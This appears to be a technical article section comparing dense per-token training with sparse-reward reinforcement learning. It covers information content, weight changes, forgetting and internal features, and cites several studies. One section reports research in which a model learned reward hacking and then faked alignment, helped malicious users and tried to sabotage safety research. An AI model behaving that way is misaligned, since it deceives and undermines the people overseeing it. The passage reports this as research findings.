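Most of the fine-tuning experiments above gave the model a target for every token, so they can't show whether the density of those targets affected what changed inside the model. Researchers can study this by training one copy of a model with supervised fine-tuning, which gives a dense signal, and another with reinforcement learning, which gives a sparse one. But the two methods usually also differ in the source of the text they train on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training on answers supplied by experts, and reinforcement learning as training on answers the model generated itself. Any difference in results could therefore come from the density of the signal or the source of the text.

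### Bits in a 1,000-token answer

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass/fail reward carries an average of one bit of information when the model passes half the time. When the model passes once in a hundred attempts, the average is only 0.08 bits, because nearly every reward is for a failure that was already expected.

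With per-token targets, a token the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits. At an average of one bit per token (a loss of about 0.7 in natural logarithms), a 1,000-token answer carries about 1,000 bits. The essay *bits per sample* notes that models trained to reason may write tens of thousands of tokens for each reward, so the gap between per-token training and training on a single reward can be wider in practice.

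The totals for whole training runs are also small. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits. For comparison, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4, which was trained on about ten trillion tokens, has about 3 bits of storage in its weights for each token.

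These bits give information about the mechanism only through its outputs, so extra bits favour one mechanism over another only where their outputs differ. Suppose that, before training, mechanism A is three times as likely to arise as mechanism B, and that both give the same probabilities on all the training text. By Bayes' rule, A is still three times as likely after a trillion tokens, because each token fits both equally well.

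Dense targets expose more of those differences. A reward for the right product is the same for any working that ends in the right number, while per-token targets penalise every departure from the working in the text. Even so, a model could learn to write the standard working but compute the product in some other way, much as Haiku described carrying the 1 without actually carrying it.

### One reward applied to every token

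A single reward still changes the probability of every token in the answer. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The loss for an attempt is

−A Σ log p(y_t),

where A is the advantage and p(y_t) is the probability of each token the model wrote. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the passes and −0.25 for the failures. For a token with a probability of 0.4, the derivative for its score is −0.45 in a passing attempt and +0.15 in a failing one. The corrections are as numerous as in supervised training, but they all share one number, so a mistake in a passing answer becomes more likely along with everything else.

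A per-token loss can also carry much less information than it appears to. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then trains on its own choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to the first token's score is −0.3 if the model chose that token, which happens 70% of the time, and +0.7 otherwise, so it averages zero. If the model trains only on its own answers that pass a check, the loss covers every token, but all the useful information comes from the check.

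### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged (they moved by no more than 0.00001), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread through nearly every part of the network. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed originally, they got almost the same models.

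In these figures, training with a sparse reward left more of the network unchanged, but further comparisons suggested that the cause was the training text rather than the reward. DPO, one of the methods in the table, trains on fixed pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

| Training | Text compared with the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
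| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | Close | 91.2% |
| The same approach over repeated rounds | Close | 69.4% |
| Supervised, on unfamiliar answers | Distant | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar text | Close | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | Distant | under 8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the main cause was how closely the training text matched what the model would already write. The rows come from several models and training recipes, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference between close and distant text is large.

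Weights may also appear unchanged because their updates were too small for the number format to record. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the unchanged weights in their own experiments to bfloat16, which stores numbers with limited precision. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 has no effect. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was the same and the updates were no longer sparse.

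The number of weights changed is a poor predictor of how much behaviour can change. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million trainable parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model, matched full training when the model was rewarded for correct answers. Small changes in the right places can evidently improve a skill substantially.

### What the model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with the same prompts for supervised training and reinforcement learning. The reward was pass or fail, with no added penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared those that performed similarly on the new task. Supervised training consistently reduced performance on unrelated tests more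 than reinforcement learning, which left it nearly unchanged. The same happened with a model that controlled a simulated robot.

For the mathematics and science tasks, the supervised answers came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the two training methods differed in their text as well as in how dense the supervision was. A small image experiment helped to separate these differences. The researchers pretrained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to indicate whether a digit was even or odd by outputting a digit. The reward counted any digit of the same parity as correct, while one supervised version always used 0 as the target for even images and 1 for odd ones.

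The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the digits, closely predicted forgetting on the clothing (R² = 0.96). Changes in the weights and in the internal activity predicted it much less well (R² between 0.34 and 0.58). In the language models, the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker but still clear (R² = 0.71).

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose the image is a 6, and the starting model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "6", 0.2 to "8", 0.1 to "0" and 0.2 to the odd digits together. Discarding the odd answers and keeping the proportions of the rest gives 0.625 to "6", 0.25 to "8" and 0.125 to "0". This is the fully correct distribution closest to the original. Its divergence is −log 0.8, or about 0.22, when the starting model's probabilities are used to predict the new model's answers. A model that always answers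 "0" is also fully correct, but its divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest correct solution under idealised conditions, which real networks don't fully meet.

Supervised training with labels drawn from the closest correct distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. A per-token loss therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the choice of target outputs seems to explain most of the difference.

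The researchers also compared four training methods on the science task. Two trained the model on its own answers, and two used answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also penalised wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, whether or not the method included penalties.

### Internal features after each kind of training

Models trained per token and models trained on a single reward differ greatly inside when their training text also comes from different sources. Shenfeld and colleagues ran their models on random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured how well each model's internal activity preserved the similarities between paragraphs found in the starting model. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, for models with similar accuracy on the new task.

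Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for particular features. They trained copies of two Qwen models on the same mathematics problems, with either a teacher model's full solutions or a reward for the right final answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0% | 77.6% |
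| After supervised training | 69.2% | 30.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% |

To compare the models' internals, they used a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features for the activity of several models. Each feature has separate output weights for each model. If those weights have a total size of 4 for the trained model and 1 for the starting model, the feature scores 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and belongs mostly to the trained model. Most features scored near 0.5 after both kinds of training. Supervised training produced many features above 0.8, and some of the starting model's features almost disappeared. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme, and a third model, from the Llama family, showed the same pattern.

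Shi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the training method, because the problems and starting models were the same. But the supervised copies learned to reproduce a teacher's reasoning, while the others learned from their own. The extra features might encode the teacher's style and steps, and the experiment doesn't show whether an equally dense signal on the model's own text would also produce them.

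They also identified small sets of features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, that were more active when reinforcement learning had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions they had newly learned to answer. Strengthening them in the starting models corrected 12.5% to 56% of earlier errors. The second result is weaker evidence because the starting models had got all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise the score. Still, together the results suggest that reinforcement learning worked partly by making better use of features that were already present.

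*Capsule Lens* (2026) reviews conflicting claims about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely or can add new abilities when training is long. It also reports that whether the common summary "supervised training memorises, reinforcement learning generalises" holds depends on the data, the model and the training settings.

### A grade for every token of the model's own answer

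On-policy distillation is dense like supervised training but uses the model's own text like reinforcement learning. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model then gives a probability for each token the student chose, given everything the student had written before it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses the reward

r_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t).

The reward is zero if the student and teacher give a token the same probability, and about −3.0 if the student gives it 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores heavily penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the earlier text. A single reward would have treated all of those tokens the same way.

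In the most direct comparison of signal density, researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final level. With the teacher's denser signal, the new copy reached the same score on a mathematics competition in fewer than ten steps, and its divergence from the teacher fell close to zero, meaning that their outputs were nearly the same. In another run, training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem was enough to come close to the teacher's score. A single problem could be enough only because the starting model already had most of the skill.

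A second experiment tested forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, then tried to restore its ability to follow instructions by distilling from the original model:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained only on documents | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% conversations | 36% | 79% |
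| The mixed version after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The dense signal restored most of the lost behaviour without removing the new knowledge. This is further evidence that density doesn't cause forgetting, although it comes from one kind of task, and the teacher was an earlier version of the same model.

Training a model on its own text can still degrade it. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned it on its own answers with the ordinary per-token loss. The proposed explanation is that each batch is a slightly uneven sample, so the model drifts a little even though the average correction starts at zero, as in the two-token example. The fixed answers then no longer match what the model would write. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps generating new answers and the teacher stays the same.

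It is also unclear how much of the dense signal is useful. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* found that the teacher's scores contain substantial noise because the teacher has to score text unlike its own. According to that analysis, on-policy distillation works mainly by suppressing the student's low-probability tokens, and the teacher's guidance contributes less.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, similarly argues that the number of bits in a training signal matters less than their relevance to the task. A reward for solving a problem depends only on whether the model solves it, while most next-token errors are unrelated to the solution. This would explain why reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps. The distillation result fits this argument, because the dense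 signal there targeted the same behaviour as the reward and trained the model faster.

None of these experiments measured the distilled model's internals. Because the two methods started from the same weights and produced matching outputs, they may also have produced similar mechanisms, but the student that kept its hidden Korean skill shows that matching outputs don't guarantee this. Comparing features after reinforcement learning with features after on-policy distillation from the resulting model would test the effect of supervision density much more cleanly than the existing comparisons do.

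### Broad changes from a narrow reward

The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. If an automatic check can pass an answer that doesn't do the task, a one-bit reward can't distinguish that answer from one that does. Earning reward through such a flaw is called reward hacking.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking, through invented documents or instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to exploit the tasks' flaws. It also began to behave badly in ways the reward did not cover, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

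Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. When the researchers told the model during the original training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, it still learned to exploit them, but the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both results closely resemble those from supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. The reward was the same with and without this permission, so the meaning of the rewarded behaviour in context seems to have mattered more than the amount of feedback.

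This result complicates the view that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model intact. A model can keep its scores on general knowledge and still change in character, and tests of forgetting like those in *RL's Razor* might not detect the change. The experiment did not include a supervised model matched for performance, so it can't show whether a sparse reward makes such changes more or less likely. The researchers also supplied information about reward hacking and chose tasks with flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem would arise otherwise.

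### What changes when training starts from random weights

All the language models in these comparisons were already pretrained, so each method mostly adjusted representations learned through next-token prediction. Even if reinforcement learning preserves those representations, it would not necessarily have produced them.

Nobody can run the same comparison on language from random weights, because a sparse reward would almost never arrive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would write a particular three-token answer about once in 125 trillion attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning works when a model needs relatively few bits of information to get from its current behavior to the desired behavior, and that learning a language takes far too many.

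The finding about the source of the text also has no clear counterpart in pretraining, where all the text comes from people rather than the network and the starting network has no skills to preserve. Some fine-tuning does little damage because the model stays close to its starting point, but a network with random weights has to move far from its own.

Games and small artificial tasks offer better tests, because networks can learn them from random weights with either kind of signal. In the small transformers that learned addition, a separate loss for each digit led to a different mechanism from one loss for the whole number. But both versions had an exact target for every sum, so neither was trained on anything like a single reward for a long series of choices.

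A closer test would train many small networks from random weights on one game, giving some a target for every move and others only the final result, and then compare the internals of those that ended up playing almost identically. Starting from random weights would also better match the comparison with natural selection, which is about how a sparse signal produces a mind in the first place. Fine-tuning experiments start with networks that have already developed most of their internal structure.
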